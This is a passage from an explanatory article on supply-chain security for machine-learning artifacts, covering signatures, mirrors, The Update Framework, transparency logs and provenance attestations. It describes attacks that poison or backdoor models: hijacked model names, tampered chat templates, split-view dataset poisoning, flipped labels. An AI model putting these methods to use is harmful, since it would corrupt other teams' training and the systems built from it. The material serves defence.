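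Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both listed models whose owners no longer existed. On each service, the researchers claimed an abandoned name, supplied a replacement model containing their own code, and gained access to the environment that ran it. They removed the code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names anyone could claim. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment.

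Unit 42 recommends pinning a commit and keeping a copy in storage the team controls. A request for the pinned commit should fail if it reaches the replacement repository, which doesn't contain that commit. The team has no trusted commit hash for a release it hasn't seen yet, but a signature can still help because the account's new owner can't log in as the old publisher.

This protection depends on the publisher keeping control of its login. If a publisher signed with an email address at its own domain and later let the domain expire, whoever bought the domain could receive mail sent to that address, and might be able to recover the login and sign files as the publisher. Someone who stole the login while the publisher was still active could do the same.

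Legitimate transfers of ownership cause false alarms. When one company buys another and takes over its models, the new owner signs with a different identity, so the team's check fails. The team needs confirmation from the old publisher before it accepts the new signer, ideally in a statement signed with the old identity.

### Files outside the signature

A valid signature from the right publisher doesn't protect files it leaves out. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports an attack that changes only the program that formats a model's input and output, together with its configuration file. On the five models in the main test, the attacker's change appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs without a defense. When a signature covered the weights but not these two files, the change appeared in 75% to 82% of outputs.

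The drop doesn't show that partial signing helps, because a signature on the weights has no effect on unsigned files. The paper attributes such differences to how the outputs were displayed, parsed and filtered.

Signing the whole bundle would stop the attack only for a team that also checks who signed it. The attacker in that paper uploads a repackaged copy of a genuine model, and could sign everything in it under their own identity.

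For the reward model in the running example, the team can compare the manifest with the list of files its software loads. It should also check which files the verification command excludes. IBM's command excludes only Git's own files, but the same option could exclude a chat template.

### How many publishers sign

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), the largest count available, found that very few model publishers signed their files. It measured signatures from 2015 to 2023 on Maven Central (Java packages), PyPI (Python packages), Docker Hub (container images) and Hugging Face (models), and counted a signature as good if it passed verification.

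| Registry | Signed, 2015–2023 | Signed, 2023 only | Good signatures, 2015–2023 | Good signatures, 2023 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 94.1% | 97.1% | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| PyPI | 1.2% | 0.2% | 50.2% | 48.4% |
| Docker Hub | 2.5% | 1.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20.2% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, publishers can sign commits, but few do. Of about 2 million commits in 2023, roughly 1,240 were signed, and only 296 (about one commit in 6,800) had a valid signature. Unsigned commits can follow a signed one, so someone who downloads the newest version may get files that nobody signed.

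The quality figures are hard to compare across registries. Docker Hub scored perfectly because its tool doesn't let publishers upload a bad signature, and the researchers could only measure whether a signature existed. Hugging Face shows whether it could verify a signature, but it doesn't publish its users' keys and declined to give the researchers access, so they couldn't tell why nearly 80% of its signatures failed. Some may be valid signatures whose publishers never gave Hugging Face the matching public key.

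On Maven and PyPI, problems with public keys caused over 99% of the signature failures in 2023, most often because the key had expired, was missing or had been revoked by its owner. Some publishers signed with keys that had already expired. Sigstore's short-lived keys avoid most of these problems because publishers no longer have to store, renew or distribute keys.

Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that a registry's rules affect signing rates more than news of attacks does. Maven requires signatures, and PyPI's signing rate fell after PyPI made signing less prominent in 2018. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest on a software supplier, had no clear effect on signing in any of the four registries. With so few registries, other differences between them could explain part of this. The study also found that outside Maven, a release was about 40 times as likely to be signed if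 an earlier release of the same package had been, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in getting started.

These figures predate OMS, and the Hugging Face count covers models but not datasets, so they don't show how many publishers use the new tool or how many datasets have signatures. More recent evidence, such as the NVIDIA and IBM signatures, comes from individual publishers, not another hub-wide count.

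An easier signing tool may not be enough to get people to sign. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports interviews with 17 experienced security practitioners about Sigstore. Sigstore spared them much of the work of managing keys, but integration problems, privacy concerns and organizational obstacles still limited its use. A Sigstore signature can expose the signer's email address in a permanent public log. People who publish preference datasets may have less experience with signing than these practitioners, and less time for it.

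Sigstore suggests that hubs sign unsigned models when someone uploads them. The team could then detect files that a mirror had altered, without any effort from the thousands of publishers who don't sign. This wouldn't protect against a compromised hub because, as Schorlemmer and colleagues point out, users can't detect changes a registry makes before it signs.

### Signatures that have to last

People download popular models and datasets long after their release. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) says software signatures must stay verifiable for years or decades. Most signatures in use now could become forgeable within that time.

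Sentry uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm. An earlier analysis by Sigstore found that almost all signatures in its own system used ECDSA too. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist such computers, and the leading one for signatures is ML-DSA, a standard from the US agency NIST.

Support for these algorithms is incomplete. Sigstore (2025) planned to let users sign with post-quantum keys before converting its own services. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes changes that let operators of Sigstore's services choose which algorithms to accept and let users choose which to sign with. The company also wrote versions of ML-DSA and LMS, an algorithm whose security depends only on hash functions, in the programming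 language Sigstore uses. But in October, Sigstore (2026) released a code library whose description lists only ECDSA, Ed25519 and RSA for signing, and a quantum computer could break all three.

One difficulty is the size of ML-DSA signatures. OpenSSF gives 3,309 bytes for ML-DSA-65, the middle of the standard's three security levels, and about 70 for ECDSA. The difference is trivial beside a 140 GB model but adds up in a public log that stores every signature. Transparency.dev's *Simplicity through Transparency*, a summary of a conference talk, presents a redesign of Sigstore that responds to this problem.

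On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks problems about structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA signatures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, studied the results before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack doesn't threaten ML-DSA at the sizes people use. The attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest version. Older attacks would take much less work, and even they are far out of reach. The panel expects the new attack to improve.

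*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advised people who already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster, starting with critical systems.

A separate warning concerned older cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported on December 2 that AI companies had told US security agencies about discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software. It didn't say that anyone had broken these methods. An executive order from June 2026 requires the most important systems to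 use post-quantum signatures by 2031.

A publisher signing a dataset today would be wrong to delay post-quantum signatures because of the lattice results, since ECDSA is far easier for a quantum computer to break than ML-DSA. CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. A publisher could sign the same manifest with both ML-DSA and LMS and tell downloaders to require both signatures, so a forger would have to break two unrelated algorithms. CIRG also recommends systems whose algorithms are easy to replace, a property NIST (2025) calls cryptographic agility.

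Once quantum computers can forge ECDSA signatures, a verifier can still use an older signature if other evidence shows that it is old. Someone who forges a Sigstore signature in 2036 and dates it to 2026 would also need a matching entry in the 2026 log. The log is a Merkle tree, which relies on hash functions, and quantum computers aren't known to break those. A team that saved the log's root in 2026 could therefore detect an entry added later to the old records. Without a saved root, the team would have less protection, because the log also uses ECDSA to sign its roots.

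The team in the running example can also avoid relying on old signatures. If it checks the publisher's signature when the files arrive and stores their SHA-256 digests somewhere safe, it can recognize the same files in 2036 even if anyone can forge the signature by then.

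## Freshness and consistency: whether a mirror serves the current version to everyone

Suppose the publisher of the team's reward model discovers in March that release 2 scores confident wrong answers too highly. The publisher withdraws it and posts release 3, but the mirror keeps serving release 2. When the team downloads release 2 in June, the digests match the manifest and the signature is valid, because the publisher signed those files and nobody has altered them.

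The files have integrity and authenticity, but they aren't fresh. An artifact is fresh if it is the newest version that its publisher considers valid. Consistency is a separate property, and it means that everyone who requests the artifact gets the same version. If the mirror gave release 3 to everyone except this team, every downloader would have validly signed files, and none could tell from their own copy that someone else had a different version.

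A signature can't establish that a mirror is serving the current version or that it serves everyone the same one. The check $\text{Verify}(pk, M, \sigma) = 1$ doesn't depend on the date or on what other downloaders received, so a release that passes in January still passes in June. Sigstore's log records when somebody signed a release, so the team can find out how old release 2 is, but its age doesn't show whether a newer release exists.

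Using the withdrawn release could do as much damage as an attack, because training amplifies accidental errors in the reward model's scores as much as deliberate ones.

### What a mirror can do without a signing key

Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Look In the Mirror*, studied ten package managers, which are programs that download and install software. Their attacker runs a mirror but can't forge signatures. Three of the attacks they describe need only genuine files:

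- Replay: the mirror serves an old version that the publisher has since replaced.
- Freeze: the mirror keeps presenting today's versions as the newest, so the client never learns about later ones.
- Mismatch: the mirror combines files from different releases.

Some package managers had weaker signatures or none, so a mirror could also substitute its own packages or add unwanted ones to an installation. All ten package managers would accept an endless stream of data until the disk or memory was full.

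*Attacks on Package Managers* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues) gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. After its maintainers fix a security hole, a mirror can go on serving the old list of files, which includes the insecure version and is still correctly signed. Most of the package managers refused to replace an installed package with an older one, so this kind of replay worked only on new installations. A team downloading a reward model for the first time likewise has no earlier version to compare it with.

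A signed manifest prevents a mirror from mixing files within one release, but the team downloads the dataset and the reward model separately, each with its own manifest. If the publisher corrects 2,000 labels and retrains the reward model on the corrected data, the mirror can serve the new reward model with the old dataset, and both manifests will be valid. Portage, the package manager of Gentoo Linux, had this weakness because it signed the description of each package separately. APT, which Debian and Ubuntu use, signed one file that covered the whole repository. A mirror could still serve old files to APT users, but they all had to come from the same snapshot of the repository.

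Cappos and colleagues estimated how much difference this makes. They recorded 13 days of requests to a mirror they ran for CentOS, another Linux distribution, and assumed that an attacker could exploit 25 outdated package versions. An attacker who could mix releases would have compromised about 900 clients, compared with fewer than 500 for one who had to serve every package as it stood at a single past moment. These figures are upper bounds, since the records don't show which clients were installing a package for the first time. If the clients had also rejected old and expired lists, none would have been compromised.

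The researchers invented a company and an administrator, rented a server for $200 a month, and offered mirrors to CentOS, Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and Ubuntu. All five distributions added the mirrors to their official lists, and the mirrors then received requests, including some from military and government computers. A mirror of a model hub may need even less approval, because users can choose it themselves by changing HF_ENDPOINT.

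Some distributions made it easy for an attacker to single out certain downloaders. Fedora let a mirror's operator ask to serve all clients in a chosen range of internet addresses, such as those of one country or organization. Many distributions automatically checked that their mirrors were up to date, but an operator who recognized the checking server could send it current files and everyone else old ones.

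The researchers reported the problems to the distributions, and several began working on fixes. A few months later, *package managers still vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) found that some of the most popular package managers still didn't fully protect their users.

### How The Update Framework limits old and mixed files

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification that grew out of this research. It adds signed metadata about the repository as a whole and divides the signing among four roles:

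| Role | What it signs | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Stolen keys |
| Targets | The size and digest of each file | Substituted files |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets list | Mixed releases |
| Timestamp | The digest and version number of the latest snapshot | Frozen updates |

The client starts from a root file that came with its software and checks for a newer one. It then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and finally the requested file. Each piece of metadata must have enough valid signatures, a version number no lower than the last one the client accepted, and an expiry date that hasn't passed.

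Suppose a hub uses TUF with timestamps that expire after 24 hours. When the publisher withdraws release 2, the hub signs a targets list without it, a new snapshot, and timestamp number 501. If a mirror keeps serving timestamp 500, a client that has already received 501 rejects it as a rollback. A client that has received only 500 can't detect the withdrawal until that timestamp expires, within 24 hours, when it stops and reports a possible freeze. If the mirror sends the new snapshot with the old targets list, the client rejects them because the list's version number doesn't match the one in the snapshot.

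The mirror can still block an update by sending nothing, but the client then detects the failure. In the same situation, the Hugging Face library uses the files already in its cache.

A mirror can hide a withdrawal for at most the lifetime of the timestamp. A shorter lifetime protects downloaders better, but every client stops updating if the hub's signing service is down for longer than that lifetime.

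Signature thresholds limit the damage from stolen keys. If the root role requires signatures from three of five keys, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of stealing each one, the chance of getting at least three is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.05^k \, 0.95^{5-k} \approx 0.12\%$$

compared with 5% for a single key. The benefit is smaller if the same person looks after several keys or keeps them in the same place.

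TUF recommends storing the root, targets and snapshot keys offline. The timestamp key has to stay online because a program uses it all the time, so it is easier to steal. A thief who had only that key could keep presenting an old snapshot as current until the snapshot expired, but couldn't add a file.

These protections don't help a team that gets its first root file from the dishonest mirror, because the mirror's operator can list their own keys in that file. The client also needs a roughly correct clock to detect expiry.

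### Which registries use TUF

Hackage, the package registry for the programming language Haskell, uses a security library based on TUF. Hackage signs its package index, which lets users download from mirrors they don't trust. According to a Hackage document, the signed timestamp lets clients detect a mirror that is withholding new packages. The system doesn't protect against a malicious package author or a compromised Hackage server, and the library doesn't yet support author signatures.

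PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, has taken much longer. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed TUF for it. According to The Update Framework's news page, the proposal was accepted in February 2020, and the Python Software Foundation held a public ceremony to create the first keys that October. PyPI still wasn't using the system in production in 2024, according to EuroPython's *It’s happening*, a summary of a conference talk. The speakers were starting to integrate a ready-made TUF service into PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for Ruby. *RSTUF v1.0.0 Release* (de Araujo, 2025) announced the first stable version of that service in August 2025.

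In early 2025, the Rust Project said its package index had no cryptographic protection. Its *Program management update* (2025) reports an agreement to try The Update Framework (TUF), and its *Implement Verifiable Mirroring Prototype* sets out the plan for 2026, which starts with tests on the project's own servers before any user's software checks the metadata.

Scale is one difficulty. Rust's registry has about 250,000 package files and receives three to five updates a minute, which the project considers too much for a TUF list with an entry for every file. It is therefore testing designs in which TUF signs only the root of a Merkle tree, so that a client can check one file out of 250,000 with 18 digests, or 576 bytes. A model hub would have the same problem. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted 2 million commits to Hugging Face models in 2023, or nearly four a minute.

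Sigstore also uses TUF, to distribute the keys that users need to check its certificates and log. This keeps those keys current, but a team can't use it to check whether a model signed through Sigstore is the latest release.

### Transparency logs and witnesses

TUF doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the same version. Until a timestamp expires, a mirror can serve the new version to some people and the old one to others. Someone who holds enough of the hub's signing keys can also sign two different files as release 3 and give each to a different group, and every check will succeed for both groups.

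A transparency log lets everyone compare what they received with the same public record. The programming language Go has one, called the checksum database (Google, 2023). It lists the SHA-256 digest of every version of every public module (a Go package), and Go's standard download tool compares each new module with it. If two people received different code for the same version, at least one of them would get an error.

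A hub could keep a similar log, with one entry per release that records the artifact's name, version and manifest digest. The entries would form a Merkle tree, and the operator would sign the root each time the log grew.

The operator shows that release 3 is in the log by sending an inclusion proof, which works like the earlier proof that a chunk belongs to a file. For a log with a billion entries, the proof contains 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

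A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since the team last looked. Suppose the team saved the root $R_6$ when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. Writing $h_{1\text{–}4}$ for the digest that covers the first four entries, the two roots are

$$R_6 = H(h_{1\text{–}4} \,\|\, h_{5\text{–}6}), \qquad R_8 = H\big(h_{1\text{–}4} \,\|\, H(h_{5\text{–}6} \,\|\, h_{7\text{–}8})\big)$$

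The operator sends the three digests on the right-hand sides, and the team checks both equations. If the operator had changed the third entry in the meantime, no single value of $h_{1\text{–}4}$ could satisfy both equations without a hash collision.

A dishonest operator can get around this by keeping two complete logs, one for the team and one for everybody else. Each log is append-only, so each group's proofs succeed. Detecting the split requires comparing roots across the groups, which independent witnesses do routinely. A witness remembers the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof to the new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Downloaders accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

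If there are $n$ witnesses and downloaders require $k$ signatures, any two groups of $k$ witnesses share at least $2k - n$ members. An honest witness won't sign two conflicting histories, so the operator needs at least that many dishonest witnesses to get both signed. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness could be enough. A threshold of four raises the minimum to three, but updates would then stop for everyone if two witnesses went offline.

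A mirror can also replay an old root of the log with its witness signatures. If witnesses date their signatures, downloaders can reject a root that is more than, say, a day old.

### What detection cannot undo

A log makes a bad release visible but doesn't stop anyone from publishing it, and somebody still has to check the log. Suppose an intruder uses stolen keys to publish a false release 3, and the real publisher notices the unfamiliar log entry two weeks later. By then the team may have finished a training run with the false release.

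The log entry identifies the bad version exactly, but deleting the reward model doesn't change the weights it helped to train. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either, so the team has to go back to a checkpoint from before the download and repeat the run. If the team shared training examples selected with the reward model, other groups have to find and remove them. If the download contained malicious code, the team also has to replace any passwords or keys that the code could have read.

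A team that waits a week before using a new release gives others time to notice a problem. But when the new release corrects a flaw in the old one, the team knowingly uses the flawed version for that week.

### Datasets whose contents change after publication

Downloaders can get inconsistent data even if every mirror serves the correct file. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user fetches the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called split-view poisoning, in which later downloaders get a different image from the one the publisher saw at the same address. The attacker only has to buy an expired domain that the dataset links to.

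For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in the ten datasets first studied, depending on the dataset. In an updated table that includes three datasets from 2023, the range is 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken almost a year.

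To test whether such small shares matter, Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make a safety filter treat a harmless image as explicit succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also bought several domains from each dataset and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none.

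Publishers can defend against changed images by publishing a digest of each image, so that downloaders can discard any that no longer match. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 digests, including LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, to check the digests. The three datasets from 2023 had no digests, though they came out after the first version of the paper. Two older datasets had digests, but most of the scripts people used to download those datasets didn't check them.

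Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Websites routinely resize and recompress images, so most of the other 1.8 million were probably harmless. A comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design an image to pass it.

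The team's 60,000 text pairs are in the downloaded file itself, so this attack doesn't affect them. It could affect an image preference dataset if the publisher supplied only the images' addresses. Digests also wouldn't help if a publisher gave different lists to different people, so Carlini and colleagues recommend a public log for datasets as well.

### A malicious package that stayed in Go's mirror

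A cache that never changes its files prevents this kind of drift, but it also preserves malicious files. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes a package that imitated BoltDB, a database module that 8,367 other Go packages depend on. The fake had a nearly identical name and gave its author control of any machine running it.

The fake entered Go's public module mirror in November 2021. The mirror keeps a permanent copy of each version it fetches, and Go's tools download from it by default. Its author later changed the version label on GitHub to point to clean code, so people who reviewed the project there saw nothing wrong but still got the malicious copy when they installed it. TechSpot reports that the mirror served that copy until at least early February 2025. Boychenko doesn't report how many people installed it.

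Go's checksum database didn't prevent this because everyone who used the mirror received the same bytes. The copy people reviewed differed from the copy their tools installed. The team could have the same problem if it read a chat template on the hub's website and then loaded another version from its cache, so it should inspect the files it has downloaded.

Boychenko still considers permanent copies a net benefit, since they prevent an attacker who takes over a good package from replacing versions people already use. But when an author deletes a bad release, the mirror's copy may remain. The FAQ for Go's mirror includes this situation.

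Volunteers usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps it permanently, and many language datasets come from these snapshots. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot if Wikipedia didn't block the edits. They suggest delaying each snapshot's release and applying corrections made in the meantime. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

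For packages and models, a registry can keep the files fixed and publish their status separately. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) did this for the fake BoltDB by listing every version as malicious. Revision pinning also needs a separate status list, because a pinned commit returns the same files whether or not the publisher has withdrawn them. A pipeline should check a fixed digest and look up the current status before each run. The status list must also be fresh, since a mirror could serve an old copy of it as easily as an old model.

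### Freshness on model hubs

No model hub appears to offer signed expiry dates or rollback protection like TUF's. When a client requests the newest version from Hugging Face, it relies on the server to identify that version. If the request goes through a mirror, the client relies on the mirror's operator instead. NVIDIA's and IBM's model signatures cover the files in a release but don't indicate how long the release remains current.

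A team that clones the repository can detect when a mirror serves an older version than the one the team already has. Each Git commit contains the identifier of the one before it, so the team can check that the mirror's newest commit descends from its own copy's latest commit. This check doesn't detect a mirror that keeps serving the same commit after the publisher has released newer ones, and it raises a false alarm if the publisher rewrites the repository's history.

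To detect a freeze, the team can ask the hub directly for the current 40-character commit hash and look for a withdrawal notice on the model's page. A colleague on another network can make the same request, in case the team is getting a different answer from everyone else.

If the team can't reach the hub at all, it needs help from the publisher, who could sign a short statement every week with the current release's name and an expiry date. Any mirror could carry the statement, and a team that had only an expired one would know to stop and ask.

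## Provenance: how the artifact was made

Suppose the team has the current version of the right reward model, from the right publisher. According to the model card, people compared the answers in the 60,000 pairs and the publisher trained the reward model on those pairs alone. The publisher's signature covers the model card too, so the team knows who made these claims but not whether they are true.

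An artifact's provenance is a checkable account of its inputs and the process that turned them into the artifact. An artifact can be authentic even if that account is false. For example, a publisher can truthfully sign a reward model as its own work when a language model supplied the labels.

In 2023, Google compared training a model to building a program. Training turns datasets and earlier checkpoints into a new checkpoint, much as a build turns source code and libraries into software. An outsider can often verify an account of how a program was built by rebuilding it from source and comparing the bytes, but can't repeat a training run that exactly. An account of how a model was trained therefore has to come from a person or system that observed the training.

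### Attestations and the SLSA levels

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made an artifact. SLSA's *Software attestations* describes a signed envelope containing a statement, which identifies the artifact (the subject) and records the signer's claims about it (the predicate). The predicate can link to other artifacts, such as a training job's inputs. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* identifies the subject by its digest, so an attestation for one reward model doesn't apply to a file with different contents.

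in-toto also covers sequences of steps. A project's owner writes a layout, which lists the steps and who may carry out each one, and every step leaves a record of the command and the files involved. The publisher of the reward model might list merging, training and packaging, and let only its training account sign for the second. If somebody swapped the dataset between merging and training, the digest recorded after the first step wouldn't match the one recorded at the start of the next.

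SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades such records by how hard they are to fake. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | What it requires | What a forger would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of who built the artifact, how, and from what; it may be unsigned or incomplete | Almost no effort |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one |
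| 3 | A platform that also keeps jobs from influencing each other and keeps the signing key away from the job | A weakness in the platform that most attackers couldn't exploit |

Keeping the signing key away from the training job matters because the job runs the publisher's own code and often many downloaded libraries. If that code could read the key, it could sign a false record of the training run. Level 3 also helps against stolen passwords. If the team refuses models without a matching attestation, a thief who could upload files to the publisher's account would still have to break into the training platform to get one.

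A SLSA level applies to one artifact and not to its inputs, so a reward model at level 3 may have been trained on a dataset at level 0. SLSA also doesn't address producers who intentionally publish something malicious.

Using these tools for large models has been difficult. In 2023, Google recommended existing SLSA platforms only for training that didn't need GPUs or similar chips, and said SLSA needed more work on how to describe datasets and pretrained models as inputs. In 2025, Gan and Ghodsi still considered neither SLSA nor in-toto tailored to machine learning and its large files.

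### From the labels to the final checkpoint

Suppose the publisher made the 60,000 pairs by merging 40,000 from paid annotators with 20,000 from a public collection, then trained the reward model on the result. The team uses that reward model to train its own language model, which researchers call the policy. Two attestations connect the dataset to the final checkpoint:

$$A_1 = \text{Sign}_{\text{publisher}}\big(d_{\text{data}},\, d_{\text{start}},\, d_{\text{code}} \to d_{\text{RM}}\big)$$

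$$A_2 = \text{Sign}_{\text{team}}\big(d_{\text{RM}},\, d_{\text{prompts}},\, d'_{\text{start}},\, d'_{\text{code}} \to d_{\text{policy}}\big)$$

Each $d$ is a digest, and the arrow separates a job's inputs from its output. Because $d_{\text{RM}}$ is the output of the first job and an input to the second, someone with only the final checkpoint and the attestations can trace the checkpoint back to the 60,000 pairs.

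| Link | What someone signs | What a reader takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset | The digests of the merged file and of the two collections | The annotators' honesty, and everything about a collection that came without a record |
| Reward-model training job | The digests of the dataset, starting checkpoint and code | That the training platform is sound and the list of inputs complete |
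| Reward model | The digest of the finished files | Nothing new, if it equals the job's output |
| Policy training job | The digests of the reward model, prompts, starting checkpoint and code | That the team's platform is sound and its list complete |
| Final checkpoint | The digest of the finished files | That every earlier signer told the truth |

Provenance records are weakest for the labels. An annotation company could sign each batch and name the annotator, which would show who submitted each label but not whether that person read both answers or asked a chatbot to choose. The records would be accurate even if the annotator deliberately reversed labels, as the attacker did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

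Merging is easier to check than labeling. A merge script can be written to give the same output every time, so anyone with both collections could rerun it and compare the output's digest with $d_{\text{data}}$. This would reveal pairs that the publisher had quietly added or dropped. But if the public collection was downloaded without an attestation, the provenance record for those 20,000 pairs goes back only to the download.

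A training job's list of inputs can also be wrong by accident. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often this happens with Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that reruns a pipeline stage only when one of its declared inputs changes. They replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public machine-learning pipelines. In 3.3% of the changes, DVC's rule reused an old result even though code or configuration that the stage relied on had changed. The problem affected 31% of the pipelines. Of the 40 cases they checked by hand, 36 involved a real undeclared input. The true rate may be higher, because their automated analysis misses some kinds of input. Companies may be more careful than public projects, however, so their rate could be lower.

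Signatures don't help detect undeclared inputs. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also built a release check that compares signers, digests, dates and policies, and tested it on nine manipulations and faults. It blocked eight, while a check of signatures alone blocked three. The undeclared input got past both. Automatically adding the code that each stage imports to its list of inputs did help, cutting the 3.3% to 0.4%. A training platform could similarly record every file a job opens instead of relying on the publisher's list.

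### Signed declarations

A signature is the simplest support for a claim about provenance. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends the "claimant model," in which producers sign claims about an artifact and users first decide whether they trust the signer.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, an early design of this kind, adapted from a Microsoft system for authenticating photos and videos. A dataset's creator signs a manifest containing hashes of the data and the labels. A model's manifest points to the manifests of everything that went into it, such as a pretrained model and two datasets. VAMP also writes each manifest or its hash to a public ledger, which preserves the order of publication even if a signer's clock is wrong.

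VAMP can do less than the paper's title suggests. It works only if all of its own computers, its ledger and its certificate authorities are secure, and it protects data only once the creator signs it. Stokes and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that VAMP covers one class of poisoning attack.

A more recent proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), extends the chain to a model's individual answers by linking attestations for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployed system and each output. Each attestation after the first contains the hash of the previous one. The first contains the root of a Merkle tree over all the training documents, so a publisher could prove that a particular pair was among the 60,000 by revealing that pair and 16 digests totaling 512 bytes. The proof wouldn't show that the training job read the pair,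 or that it read nothing else.

In Sharif's format, the provider also records the data's license status and the number of documents flagged in a search for poison. An honest entry can still mislead, because a publisher could run a perplexity filter like the one that failed in Wu and colleagues' tests, remove whatever it flagged, and sign for a dataset that was still poisoned.

The format doesn't fit the running example very well either. A model's attestation has one field for training data and none for a reward model or starting checkpoint, whereas VAMP allows any number of pointers. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and is not a standard. It has a single author and a stated expiry date of October 2, 2026.

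A machine-learning bill of materials, or ML-BOM, lists what went into a system, including its models, datasets and configurations. CycloneDX, a format for software inventories, has a version that covers these. An entry's usefulness depends on where its information came from. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that generates these lists for training jobs, among other systems, and marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. If the tool copied "human comparisons" from the reward model's card, that entry would only be declared.

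Sharif objects that CycloneDX records provide no cryptographic verification by themselves. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose adding it by bundling these records with signatures and scan reports. They would put claims about training, such as the dataset's digest and the random seeds, into in-toto attestations tied to the model's digest. An automatic gate would then admit, quarantine or block each download, quarantining any with missing evidence for a person to review. The position paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results.

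### Hardware that reports what ran

In a signed declaration, the publisher vouches for its own training run. Trusted hardware can provide part of this evidence instead, because some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, compute a digest of it as it starts, and sign the digest with a key the manufacturer controls. A reader can then check which program ran without trusting the machine's owner, but has to trust the chip's maker and the isolation.

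A digest of the training program doesn't identify the data. The hardware's report covers the 60,000 pairs only if the program hashes them as it reads them and includes the result in the report. Even then, the report would show only that this program processed these pairs, not who labeled them.

Common formats for these reports are at an early stage of development. A draft by Tsyrulnikov defines receipts for single answers from a model running on AWS Nitro Enclaves or Intel TDX. It does not cover GPUs, which do most of the computation in training, or chains of several jobs. Another draft, the IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), specifies claims about a model's weights and the provenance of its training data, so that AI agents can present them to other organizations' systems.

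### Proving a reward model's scores

A cryptographic proof of computation shows that a given calculation produced a given result, without requiring the verifier to trust the hardware, repeat the work or see all the inputs. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi et al., 2026) applies this to private reward models that a company offers as a service. A customer sends a prompt and an answer and gets back a score. Without a proof, the customer can't tell whether the score came from the advertised model, a cheaper one or an old result.

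The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each request, it runs the model in whole-number arithmetic and records every step. Most of the work consists of matrix multiplications. To prove that $C = AB$, the company represents each matrix as a polynomial that takes the matrix's entries as its values at certain points. If the product is correct, then

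$$\tilde{C}(u,v) = \sum_{k} \tilde{A}(u,k)\,\tilde{B}(k,v)$$

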